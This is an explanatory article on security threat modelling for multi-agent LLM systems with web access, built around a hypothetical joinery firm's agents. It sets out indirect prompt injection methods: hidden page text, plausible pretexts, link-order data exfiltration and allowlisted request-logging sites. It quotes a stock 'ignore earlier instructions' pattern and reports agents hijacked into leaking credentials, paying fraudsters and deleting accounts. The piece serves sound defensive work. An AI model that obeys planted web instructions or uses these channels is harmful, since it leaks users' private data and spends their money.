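# Security threat modelling for multi-agent LLM systems with web access

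## Agents, orchestration and threat models

Security threat modelling for a multi-agent LLM system means setting out, preferably before the system goes live, what it has to protect, who might attack it and how, and what its builders will do about each kind of attack. A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text with the words its training makes likely. A multi-agent system runs several instances of such models at once, gives them tools, and has one of them divide a task among the others. Many of these systems also read the web, where anyone can publish.

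Most of the vocabulary comes from ordinary computer security and is decades old, but prompt injection, the attack that dominates the subject, got its name only in 2022.

### Agents and tool calls

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can also take actions. A tool may be a web search, a database query or a function that sends email, but the model does not run it directly. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the loop. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, including the inputs each one accepts. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The application's code runs the tool, then sends the model a new request containing the earlier messages, the model's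 reply and the tool's output. The cycle repeats until the model answers without calling a tool or stops for another reason, such as a length limit.

Ordinary software handles each tool call before it takes effect, so a program can inspect the call and refuse it, whatever text led the model to make it. The application resends tool output with every later request, so a web page that the model fetched early in a task is normally still part of its input many steps later. Claude's API puts this output in a user message and labels it as a tool result.

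Anthropic offers versions of its web search and page fetching tools that run on its own servers and may perform several searches before the customer's application receives a response. This saves the customer work, but it also means that the customer's code sees a page only after the model has read it.

### Orchestrators and sub-agents

An orchestrator is the agent that receives the user's task and divides it, and a sub-agent is an agent that it calls to do one part. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes this manager-style design, "agents as tools", from a handoff, in which a specialist agent takes over the conversation and answers the user directly. In the manager-style design, the orchestrator remains responsible for the reply. It calls a sub-agent as it would a search function, by sending text and receiving a result.

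The same text looks different to a sub-agent because it arrives where a user's request would. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its formal definition of a hierarchical system as a triple (*A*, *H*, *T*), where *A* is the set of agents, *H* is a tree that fixes which agent may call which, and *T* contains a separate set of tools for each agent. The human user talks only to the root agent. Every other agent has exactly one parent and treats that parent as its user.

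The orchestrator and its sub-agents communicate in ordinary prose. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) recommends that each delegation contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. Anthropic's engineers had started with short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", and found that one sub-agent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. By default, a sub-agent starts with a fresh conversation and returns only its final message to the parent, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. The orchestrator therefore receives a summary of the web pages the sub-agent read, not the pages themselves.

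Sub-agents also tend to know little about each other. In the design that *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) treats as typical of industry, only the orchestrator knows of all the agents, and no sub-agent knows that the others exist. The paper points out that this limits what one compromised sub-agent can do and makes the orchestrator a single point of control that has to stay reliable.

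Firms accept the added complexity because multi-agent systems do better on some tasks. In 2025, Anthropic found that a lead agent with sub-agents beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test, though multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as a chat. OpenAI advises developers to start with one agent whenever they can, since splitting work among more agents adds prompts and places that need approval.

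Multi-agent teams can now be very large. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run in which one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Two months earlier, dozens of agents and a human researcher had taken 11 days to produce the first such proof. All thousand agents worked in sandboxes without internet access, and a single gateway connected them to the model, a shared code repository and a shared database. Outsiders had no ready way to feed the agents new text during the run, so a much smaller system with web access can be far more exposed.

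### A research assistant for a small firm

A hypothetical joinery firm with twelve staff buys oak from three timber merchants. Its research assistant consists of four agents. The orchestrator talks to the staff, and its only tools are the other three agents. The web agent can search the web and fetch pages. The files agent can search and read the firm's shared drive, which holds contracts, client records and payroll, but cannot change anything there. The mail agent can look up addresses in the firm's contact list and send email from the firm's account. In this basic version, nobody approves emails before they are sent.

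One morning the owner wants to know whether the firm still gets a good price for oak. An ordinary run goes like this:

1. The owner asks the orchestrator to compare the merchants' current list prices with what the firm pays under contract, and to email the bookkeeper a one-page summary.
2. The orchestrator calls the web agent. Its message names the three merchants and the grade of board, and asks for a table of prices with the address of each page.
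3. The web agent issues a search call and then several fetch calls. Software outside the model runs them, and the text of each page enters the web agent's conversation.
4. The web agent returns a table of three prices and three links.
5. The orchestrator calls the files agent and asks for the agreed price and the end date in each merchant's contract.
6. The files agent searches the drive, reads three contracts and returns three prices and three dates.
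7. The orchestrator compares the figures, writes the summary, and calls the mail agent with the instruction to send this text to the bookkeeper.
8. The mail agent looks up the bookkeeper's address and issues a send call. The mail software delivers the message, and the mail agent reports success.
9. The orchestrator tells the owner that the summary is on its way and repeats the main result.

Although nothing has gone wrong in this example, the mail agent received a single message from its "user" in step 7 that mixed the orchestrator's own wording with figures from public websites and confidential contracts.

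### The four questions

Threat modelling means analysing a representation of a system, often a diagram, for security and privacy problems. Shostack (2024) writes in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* that four questions organise most modern threat modelling.

A team begins by asking "What are we working on?" Shostack objects to the common rewording "What are we building?" because it suggests that the team must analyse the whole system, including finished parts, rather than the part it is changing now. Teams usually answer with a data-flow diagram, which shows the components and what passes between them. The nine steps above contain most of such a diagram.

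The next question, "What can go wrong?", is easier to answer with some definitions. An asset is something of value that needs protection. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* counts intangible things such as customer trust as assets, alongside money and passwords. The joinery firm's assets include its contract prices and its reputation with the people it emails. An adversary is a potential attacker with particular aims and means. One plausible adversary is a merchant that wants to know what the firm pays the other two merchants, and whose only means is control of its own website. A trust boundary is a line in a system where data or requests pass between parties that deserve different levels of trust, such as the line between the public internet and a private network. The attack surface is all the points where an adversary can put something into the system or get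 something out of it. For this merchant, it includes the price page that the web agent fetches.

Many teams go through the diagram with STRIDE to prompt ideas. STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat whose initials form its name. Spoofing is claiming a false identity, such as by sending an email that appears to come from the owner. Tampering is changing data without authorisation, such as a price in a stored contract. Repudiation is doing something and then denying it, which is easy where no log records who asked for what. Information disclosure is leaking sensitive data to people with no right to it. Denial of service is crashing or overloading a system so that its users cannot work. Elevation of privilege is gaining rights that nobody granted, as when the author of a web page gets an email sent from the firm's account.

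Microsoft recommends STRIDE for newcomers who might otherwise miss a whole category of threat, but warns that it does not replace thinking like an attacker. The warning matters for agents because a single attack can span several categories. An attacker could plant a sentence that the system treats as the owner's request, and so use the mail agent's permissions to leak a contract. A team that checks spoofing, elevation of privilege and information disclosure separately may miss how they connect. Security teams have since written frameworks specifically for agents.

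A technical fix is only one possible answer to "What are we going to do about it?" Shostack lists mitigating, eliminating, accepting and transferring a risk. The owner could mitigate the risk by approving each outgoing email, or eliminate it by removing the mail agent and pasting the summary into a message by hand. Insurance would transfer part of the cost. Accepting the risk is also legitimate if somebody does so knowingly.

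The last question is "Did we do a good job?" The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, uses "good enough" instead of "good". Shostack sees the appeal of that wording for beginners but thinks it draws attention away from the long term, such as whether later tests and incident reports turn up fewer problems than before.

### Prompt injection

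The first threat to systems built on language models is prompt injection, in which an adversary writes text that leads a model to follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. In direct prompt injection, the adversary is the user and types the instructions in. In indirect prompt injection, the adversary hides them in a web page, email, document or other content that an agent reads while doing a task for someone else.

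Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that everyone had until then assumed the person attacking a model was the person prompting it. They showed that an attacker with no access to a system could steer it by placing text where the system was likely to retrieve it. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat could read a user's open web page through a browser sidebar, and instructions on that page affected the model even when the user couldn't see them. They compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code, because the model may carry out instructions in it. The timber merchant could try the same thing by adding instructions for AI systems to its price page, in lettering too faint for customers to notice.

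A language model cannot simply treat a web page as data because of how it computes its output, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. Given a sequence of tokens *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ, the model estimates how likely each possible next token *x*ₜ₊₁ is. The operator's instructions, the owner's request and the merchant's page are all parts of that one sequence, and nothing in the computation restricts which parts can act as instructions.

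Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and a badly written website passes it to the database to run. Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's value so that the database never interprets the value as a command. Language models have no equivalent to parameterised queries. Developers can train a model to prioritise real instructions, or mark outside text as data, and both make attacks harder. David C regards such measures as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology does not contain, and thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. That judgement concerns the model itself, and software around the model can still keep commands and data at least partly separate.

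### The confused deputy

David C suggests the confused deputy as a better comparison than SQL injection. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so staff had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When one user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the compiler overwrite the bills.

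A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is induced to use it by someone who lacks that authority. Hardy argued that the compiler in his example was vulnerable because it drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own special permission, and could not state which one a given write relied on. Checking file names would not have helped much, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories and any list of forbidden files would have needed constant revision. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. To direct the compiler's output to the billing file, a user would have had to give the compiler a capability for that file, and ordinary users had none.

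The joinery firm's mail agent is in a similar position, because it can send email in the firm's name and acts on text that comes partly from strangers. In the compiler's case, the user's request was clear, and the fault was that the operating system relied on the wrong permission. An agent can also mistake whose request it is carrying out, which is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises builders to limit the damage that confusion can do. Capabilities would help limit that damage. If software outside the models took the permitted recipient from the owner's original request, the mail agent could write only to the bookkeeper. This would block email to a planted address, but the agent could still send the bookkeeper a planted false price.

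## What a web connection changes in the trust boundaries

A local sandbox is a confined environment in which agents run on inputs that the operator chose, with no intended path to the outside. Its threat model can be short because it rests on five assumptions:

- The operator chose every input.
- Nothing leaves.
- Effects stay inside, and the operator can reverse them.
- One run does not affect another.
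- The operator knows everyone who supplies content or receives data.

Researchers can keep all five and still study web agents. In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) tested browsing agents in The Zoo, a set of imitation web applications that run in containers on one private network. They could inspect the applications' stored data and reset everything to the same starting state, and hostile text appeared only where their own attack software had put it. Researchers have none of these controls on the open web. Even a sandbox with a single permitted network path depends on the security of that path, and one such path has already failed in practice.

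### Five grades of web access

"Web access" can range from searching saved copies of pages to fetching live pages, installing packages, browsing while logged in, and making purchases with the firm's money. These types of access differ in how much of the sandbox model still applies. They do not follow a strict order, since a coding agent may install packages without browsing at all.

| Grade of access | Operator chose the inputs | Nothing leaves | Effects confined and reversible | Runs independent | Parties known |
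|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored search index | No | Only queries, to the search provider | Yes | Yes | Recipients only |
| Live page fetching | No | No | Mostly | Not guaranteed | No |
| Package installation | No | No | Only in a disposable environment | Only with a fresh environment each time | No |
| Browsing while logged in | No | No | Only as far as the account's limits | No | No |
| Posting or buying | No | No | No | No | No |

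OpenAI's *Web search* lists three modes for the company's search tool: live (the default), cached and disabled. In cached mode, the agent searches saved web content. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, a setting for people who handle sensitive data, also limits browsing to cached pages so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. A timber merchant whose page is in the cache therefore cannot see what the agent looked for. But the merchant still wrote the text on that page, and OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that cached content can contain malicious instructions. Cached content may also be old, with no indication of when OpenAI saved it, which matters to a firm that wants this week's oak price.

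When an agent fetches a live web page, it sends a request to a server that a stranger may control. The server's owner can recognise an AI agent from the name its software sends with the request, and return a page that human visitors never see. The owner can also log one visit and tailor the response to the next, so runs that share no memory inside the firm may still influence each other through the website.

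Packages are software published for others to reuse, and installing one often means running a stranger's code. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes the settings for Codex, the company's coding agent, when it works in the cloud. Setup scripts run first with full internet access, and the agent then runs with none by default. Customers can allow access to a preset list of 71 domains, mostly hosts of code and packages, and can restrict requests to methods meant for reading. But anyone can open an account on an approved host such as github.com, and OpenAI lists malware and vulnerable code among the risks. The operator can delete the environment afterwards, but this does not help if the firm has already shipped software containing a bad package.

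An agent on a developer's computer may be able to do lasting damage without a package. The security researcher Johann Rehberger asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to summarise a web page and got it to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

An agent that browses while logged in carries the user's identity from site to site. Browsers' same-origin policy stops a script on one website from reading data on another, but it does little against an agent that reads a page in one tab and types what it learned into the next, because each step is something the user may legitimately do. Syros and colleagues argue that browser defences in general assume human judgment and limited human attention. Their software found 44 attacks on four web applications, and three of those attacks crossed from one application to another.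 Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", describes a simpler case from October 2025, in which the security team at the browser company Brave directed an AI browser called Fellou to a page with planted instructions. Fellou then opened the user's Gmail and sent the title of a recent email to another site.

Posts and purchases cannot be reliably undone, and they can go wrong even without an attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a hypothetical invoice agent that notices a subscription is about to lapse and renews it to continue its work. The vendor and amount may be within the rules, but the company now has a contract that nobody requested. Public posts carry a further risk because other agents, including later runs of the same system, may read them. For write actions in connected apps, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* tells administrators to consider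 who can see the result. An attacker who can see it can use the action to extract data.

### Why reading is also sending

To fetch a page, an agent's software must send the page's address to the server, and websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an attacker can induce a model to request an address containing private data, then read that data in the server's log. The user may not notice, because software can make the request in the background while loading an image or previewing a link. The joinery firm's web agent could therefore leak contract prices to a merchant's rival without anybody sending an email. Search queries can also leak data, so OpenAI checks both searches and page visits for leaks in Deep Research, its research agent (*Designing agents to resist prompt injection*).

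A list of trusted sites gives limited protection. OpenAI points out that many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and that strict lists produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them. Attackers can also use some trusted sites to collect stolen data. Willison recorded two such cases in January 2026. In one, researchers extracted emails from the assistant Superhuman through Google Forms, which stores data sent in an ordinary read request. In the other, researchers extracted files from Anthropic's Claude Cowork by sending them to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own developer service.

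OpenAI checks the exact address instead of the site. A separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, records addresses it finds on the public web. ChatGPT may load those automatically, since an address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. For any other address, the system warns the user or tells the agent to look elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can fetch only addresses that the user supplied or that earlier searches and fetches returned, not ones it constructs itself. Anthropic still advises customers not to use the tool where Claude handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data.

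In July 2026 Ayush Paul found a way around Anthropic's rule in the Claude chat product, a rule that Willison (2026) had admired until then. Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet, each leading to a page with another set of letter links. Text on the site got Claude to "log in" by following the links that spelled the user's name. Claude followed only links that the site offered, but the order in which it followed them revealed the user's name, home city and employer to Paul.

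A site's owner can learn up to log₂ *k* bits from a choice among *k* links. With 26 links, one per letter, that is about 4.7 bits per fetch, so eight fetches can distinguish all 209 billion eight-letter strings. Anthropic closed this channel by no longer letting the tool follow links found on fetched pages. In *The Read-Only Lie*, dyb argues that this left the underlying condition in place, and that seems right. In principle, an exact-address check has a similar weakness if an attacker can get a crawler to record every branch of such a site in advance. Embrace The Red, in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, credits OpenAI's check with making attacks more complex but does not consider the problem solved.

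### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns that an agent is vulnerable to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can plant instructions in the content to make the agent collect the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

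A single tool may combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a code-hosting site, that could read issues filed by strangers, open private code and publish proposed changes. Vendors had usually dealt with such attacks on their own products by blocking the ways data could be sent out. They cannot do that for a user who combines tools from several suppliers, and Willison has little faith in products that promise to filter out the attacks. A filter that catches 95% of them is inadequate by web security standards, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

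The trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker who gets the joinery firm to order the wrong timber has stolen no data, but the firm still has a yard full of the wrong timber. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widened the test to include such harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties within a session:

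- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs to process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and change state or communicate externally should not act autonomously without a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta applies this rule to an email assistant that summarises a user's inbox and writes replies. The developers could remove the untrusted input by letting it read only mail from trusted senders, or remove the sensitive data by running it in a test environment. They could also restrict its external communication by limiting it to trusted recipients or having the user approve each draft. An agent may also change configuration during a session. It could browse the web first and read internal data later, provided that it permanently loses the ability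 to communicate externally before it sees the data.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison described the rule as the best practical advice then available. He also discussed a study in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one, with success rates above 90% for most.

Meta acknowledges that the rule does not address an agent's ordinary mistakes or false information in its answers, and that a user who approves a warning without reading it can defeat a compliant design. The rule's diagram originally labelled each pair of properties "safe", but critics pointed out that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm without any private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk", and a co-author explained that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that matter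 little. The rule holds under that definition, but applying it then depends largely on deciding which systems are sensitive.

McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, makes the more practical objection that the most useful agents need all three properties, because firms want agents that read their data, take in outside information and act on both. McKerchar calls this "the architectural cost of usefulness" and warns that people asked to approve too many actions start approving them by habit. He also distinguishes injected instructions that disappear when a session ends from those the agent writes into its long-term memory. A rule that counts properties within one session can miss the second kind, because the agent may read a hostile page in one session and open a contract in a later one.

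### Four agents pass, one system fails

The joinery firm's web agent has A and C, because it reads strangers' pages and sends requests to their servers. The files agent has B but not C, and arguably has A, since the merchants may have drafted some of the contracts on the drive. The mail agent has B through the contact list and C through the firm's email account. The orchestrator's own tools give it none of the three. Someone who reviewed each agent's own tools would pass all four, because no agent has all three.

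Suppose a merchant adds a note about a price-matching scheme to its price page, with a request to send current supply contracts to a given address. The web agent copies the note into its table. If the orchestrator treats the note as part of the job, it asks the files agent for the three contracts and tells the mail agent to send them. Each sub-agent does its intended job, but the system as a whole reads untrusted content, holds private data and communicates with outsiders, so it fails both Willison's test and Meta's.

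Delegating to sub-agents does not solve this, even though a sub-agent normally starts each task with a fresh context window, which Meta treats as a new session. The orchestrator writes the message that opens that window after reading what the other agents returned, so their output can still influence the sub-agent. The Rule of Two is therefore only meaningful here if a "session" covers the whole job, from the owner's request to the last sub-agent's reply.

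The same division of labour appeared in a real product in November 2025. PromptArmor, a security firm, hid instructions in tiny print on a web page made to look like a software guide, and tested them on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. According to Willison, the agent gathered credentials and code from the user's files and had a browser sub-agent open a URL containing them. Antigravity restricted the browser to a list of domains, but the default list included a site where anyone can record incoming requests.

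### Tracing paths through the whole system

Adding up the properties of all the agents catches the joinery firm's problem, but it would also flag agents that never exchange anything. A graph is more exact. Its nodes are the sources, agents, data stores, tools and outside destinations, and an arrow runs from *u* to *v* if content at *u* can influence what happens at *v*. Let *S* be the set of untrusted sources and *K* the set of sensitive actions and outside destinations. The system is exposed if a path leads from a node in *S*, through at least one agent's decision, to a node in *K*, and the path has no check that holds regardless of what the agents have read. Data theft, the special case that the lethal trifecta describes, also requires that private data can reach the outside destination through agents the attacker can steer.

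When *n* sub-agents all exchange messages with an orchestrator, content can travel from any one of them to any other in two steps, which gives *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. The joinery firm's three sub-agents form six pairs, and six sub-agents would form thirty. Giving one sub-agent web access therefore lets content from strangers reach all the others. This is one reason why a multi-agent system can be insecure even if each agent is secure on its own, which researchers have also proved formally.

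The arrows have to show influence as well as copied text. A merchant's sentence can change whom the orchestrator emails even if none of its words appear in the email. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) identifies this as the main difficulty in adapting taint tracking, the established method of following untrusted input through a program, to LLM agents. Its auditing tool, NeuroTaint, looks for cases where a source affected the model's decision, or where an agent stored something and used it in a later session. It analyzes records of past runs, so it helps investigate attacks but does not block them.

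*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) checks the graph while the system is running. In its main example, one agent retrieves sensitive content, another rewrites it and a third sends it out, and each step looks acceptable alone. SafeFlow attaches labels such as "sensitive read" to a task, carries them along every message between agents, and holds back irreversible actions until it has examined the whole path. On four benchmarks, it cut the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell by four to five percentage points. Attackers who added standard jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's refusals) still succeeded in up to 32.3% of cases. The benchmarks include harmful requests by users as well as planted content, so these figures do not measure web attacks alone. SafeFlow's rules are deterministic, but it relies on a language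 model to assign some labels and reconstruct context, so the rules may be applied to an incorrect graph.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) provides a stronger guarantee with a simpler record. Software outside the models records the types of action taken in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. If every harmful outcome requires at least one pair of action types, and the rules forbid such a pair for each outcome, then no sequence of permitted actions can produce the harm. When an agent attempts the second action in a forbidden pair, the first is already on record, so the software refuses the second. The proof assumes that the list of forbidden pairs is complete and does not change during the session. It also requires the software to check actions one at a time, because two sub-agents working in parallel could otherwise each get approval for one action in a forbidden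 pair before either action was recorded.

For the joinery firm, three paths start at a merchant's price page:

1. Through the web agent, the orchestrator and the mail agent to an address of the merchant's choosing.
2. Through the web agent and the orchestrator back to the web agent, which fetches an address containing contract prices from the merchant's own server.
3. Through the web agent, the orchestrator and the mail agent to the bookkeeper, who receives a false price.

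The firm can close the path to a planted address by letting an agent that reads contracts email only the bookkeeper. Banning live fetches in any session where an agent reads a contract would close the path through the merchant's server, but the owner's request needs both. The firm could instead block live fetches only after an agent has opened a contract, or use cached search and accept older prices. None of these rules would stop the false price, and neither would a fixed recipient.

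## How hostile web content takes over the first agent

All three of the joinery firm's exposed paths start when the web agent reads a merchant's price page. An attack requires someone to put an instruction on a page, the agent to retrieve that page, the instruction to enter the model's context, and the model to change its plan and carry out the new one. An attack can fail at any stage, so counts of hostile pages, of agents that changed their plans and of completed thefts differ enormously.

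### From a web page to an action

A merchant can put whatever it likes on its own site. An attacker without a suitable site can use one that lets visitors write. Syros and colleagues tested this with MUZZLE, a system that automatically attacks browsing agents. Their attacker had only an ordinary user's privileges on imitations of a code-hosting site, a forum and a marketplace. Comments and replies worked best on all three because they appeared on pages the agent was already going to visit. Other posts soon pushed new forum posts down the page, where the agent never saw them. A site's good reputation does not make its comments safe, since the site's owner did not write them.

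An attacker can put the instruction in plain view or hide it from people by making the text tiny, matching it to the background colour or positioning it outside the visible page. The instruction can also be in parts of the page that browsers don't display, such as comments in its code, metadata for search engines, and headers, which are technical lines that a server sends with the page. An agent that works from screenshots can pick up instructions from an image or an advertisement.

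Next, the agent has to find the page. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a security company's account of two campaigns that became public in July 2026, describes a site posing as the documentation for a Python package. Its operators filled the page's code with search terms so that it would rank highly when developers or their agents looked for help with that package. The joinery firm's merchant can skip this step because the owner names the merchant in the request.

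The tool that fetches a page determines what enters the model's context. A tool that converts pages to plain text discards headers and code comments, which removes some injections. But it also discards styling, so a sentence in white letters on a white background reaches the model as ordinary text.

An attacker is usually more likely to change the model's decision with a plausible pretext than with an open demand. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 hesitated when Syros and colleagues' system told them directly to leak a user's login details. The system then presented the leak as a verification step that the user's task required, and the agent typed the username and password into a fake login page. Hidden text on the documentation site that Zscaler found used a similar pretext, claiming that a $3 developer licence would fix an error message and giving a payment link.

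An agent that has adopted the attacker's goal may still fail to achieve it. In five attempts to make a forum agent delete its user's account, the agent running GPT-4o adopted the goal every time but deleted the account only once. The other attempts usually failed because it returned to the user's task partway through. With GPT-4.1, the agent adopted the goal and deleted the account four times. An agent is also limited by its tools, so the joinery firm's web agent could not send an email by itself.

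### How common hostile pages are

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts for known patterns of injected instructions. Most of the pages came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive, and the rest from two search engines for internet-connected servers. They validated 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, or about one page in 100,000.

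Few of these injections try to steal anything. The researchers sorted them by purpose, and some have more than one:

| Purpose | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading AI systems | 8,894 | Produce random or endless text |
| Protecting data | 4,093 | Do not train on or reuse this content |
| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 | If you are an AI, include a certain word |
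| Overriding instructions, aim unclear | 2,632 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
| Extracting data | 13 | Reveal the system's hidden instructions |

Much of this is a dispute between site owners and the companies that scrape their pages. Owners or operators placed 78% of the injections in their own content, and another 20% were in content hosted on third-party platforms. Only 1.4% came from user interactions such as comments, where MUZZLE's attacks worked best. That share may be low because attackers haven't caught up with the research yet, but Common Crawl also captures little of the content behind logins.

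About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors, and just over half were in headers. Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 as visible on the page. The wording was repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of cases. Defenders can therefore look for both hidden text and familiar phrasing. But the injections last. Of the affected pages for which the researchers found an archived copy from a year earlier, two-thirds already contained an injection then.

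The count is a lower bound because the search missed instructions in images, in most other languages and in unfamiliar wording, and could not detect sites that show their injections only to AI agents. The problem also seems to be growing. A separate Google analysis that the study cites found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

The researchers tested 100 different injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%), including six in which the model also pointed out the injection. They complied most often when given plain text, at 3.9% overall and 8% for small models. The rate was 1.1% for the page's HTML, where the model can see that the text was hidden. It was 0.2% for complete server responses, but about a quarter of those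 runs produced no usable answer because the input was too long for some models.

Nobody had tailored these injections to the models under test, and the models had no tools, so the worst outcome was a bad summary. Zscaler came closer to a real attack by giving an agent a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, in a sandbox without real money. It ran the agent on each of 26 models and sent it to the fake documentation site. Four models paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

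Zscaler's other campaign used a copy of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text claiming that the copy's address was the official one. No model accepted the copy when the real site was available for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the copy in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. An agent is therefore much harder to fool if it checks a page against a source it already has good reason to trust. The same check would help protect the joinery firm from false prices.

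Zscaler's results do not show that any user's agent paid the fraudsters, although Zscaler calls them evidence of "measurable real-world impact". The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler suspects that these payments came from earlier schemes. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-written summary, still states that the campaigns caused financial losses. The evidence does show that criminals have published working traps and that some models fall into them.

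### How often determined attackers succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test against determined attackers, a public competition. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and with government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Each of the 41 scenarios gave participants one place to insert text, such as an email, a code file or an advertisement on a web page. Participants knew which harmful action they had to cause and could read the agent's conversation up to that point. Software checked whether the agent took the action, and in most scenarios a language model also judged whether the agent's final answer hid the attack from the user.

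The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools through text were more vulnerable (4.8%) than those that operated a computer from screenshots (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%). The attacks were adaptive, because participants saw how a model responded and rewrote their text before trying again.

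A per-attempt success rate makes the defence look stronger than it is, because it counts every failed draft on the way to a success. The participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results (35%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady pace throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

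Dziemian and colleagues regard their success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because a real attacker would rarely see the agent's conversation. But the study tested only single-turn attacks. A real attacker can also develop an attack on one model and use it on another. When the researchers replayed 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, the attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time.

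MUZZLE automates attacks that plant hostile text in web pages. It first monitors an agent doing an ordinary task and ranks the parts of each page that seem to influence the agent. It then puts a placeholder in the most promising spot, has an attacking model draft and revise the text that will go there, and tests the attack by running the whole task. If the attack fails, MUZZLE diagnoses the failure and tries new wording or another spot. On three web applications, its attacks succeeded in 86.7% of runs, compared with 20% for the fixed templates of an earlier benchmark, WASP.

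That comparison used goals for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack, so 86.7% measures how reliably a finished attack repeats more than how often a new search will succeed. MUZZLE adapted to its targets' behaviour but not to defences, because none of the agents had dedicated protection against injection. The targets were also older models. The gap between 86.7% and 20% still suggests that a product that does well against fixed templates may do badly against an attacker who can revise the attack.

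Newer models resist attacks much better. The clearest series of results is in Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, according to The Decoder. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. At least one system card classes browser tests as tests of robustness against adaptive attackers, and for its Chrome extension Anthropic built an adaptive attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work.

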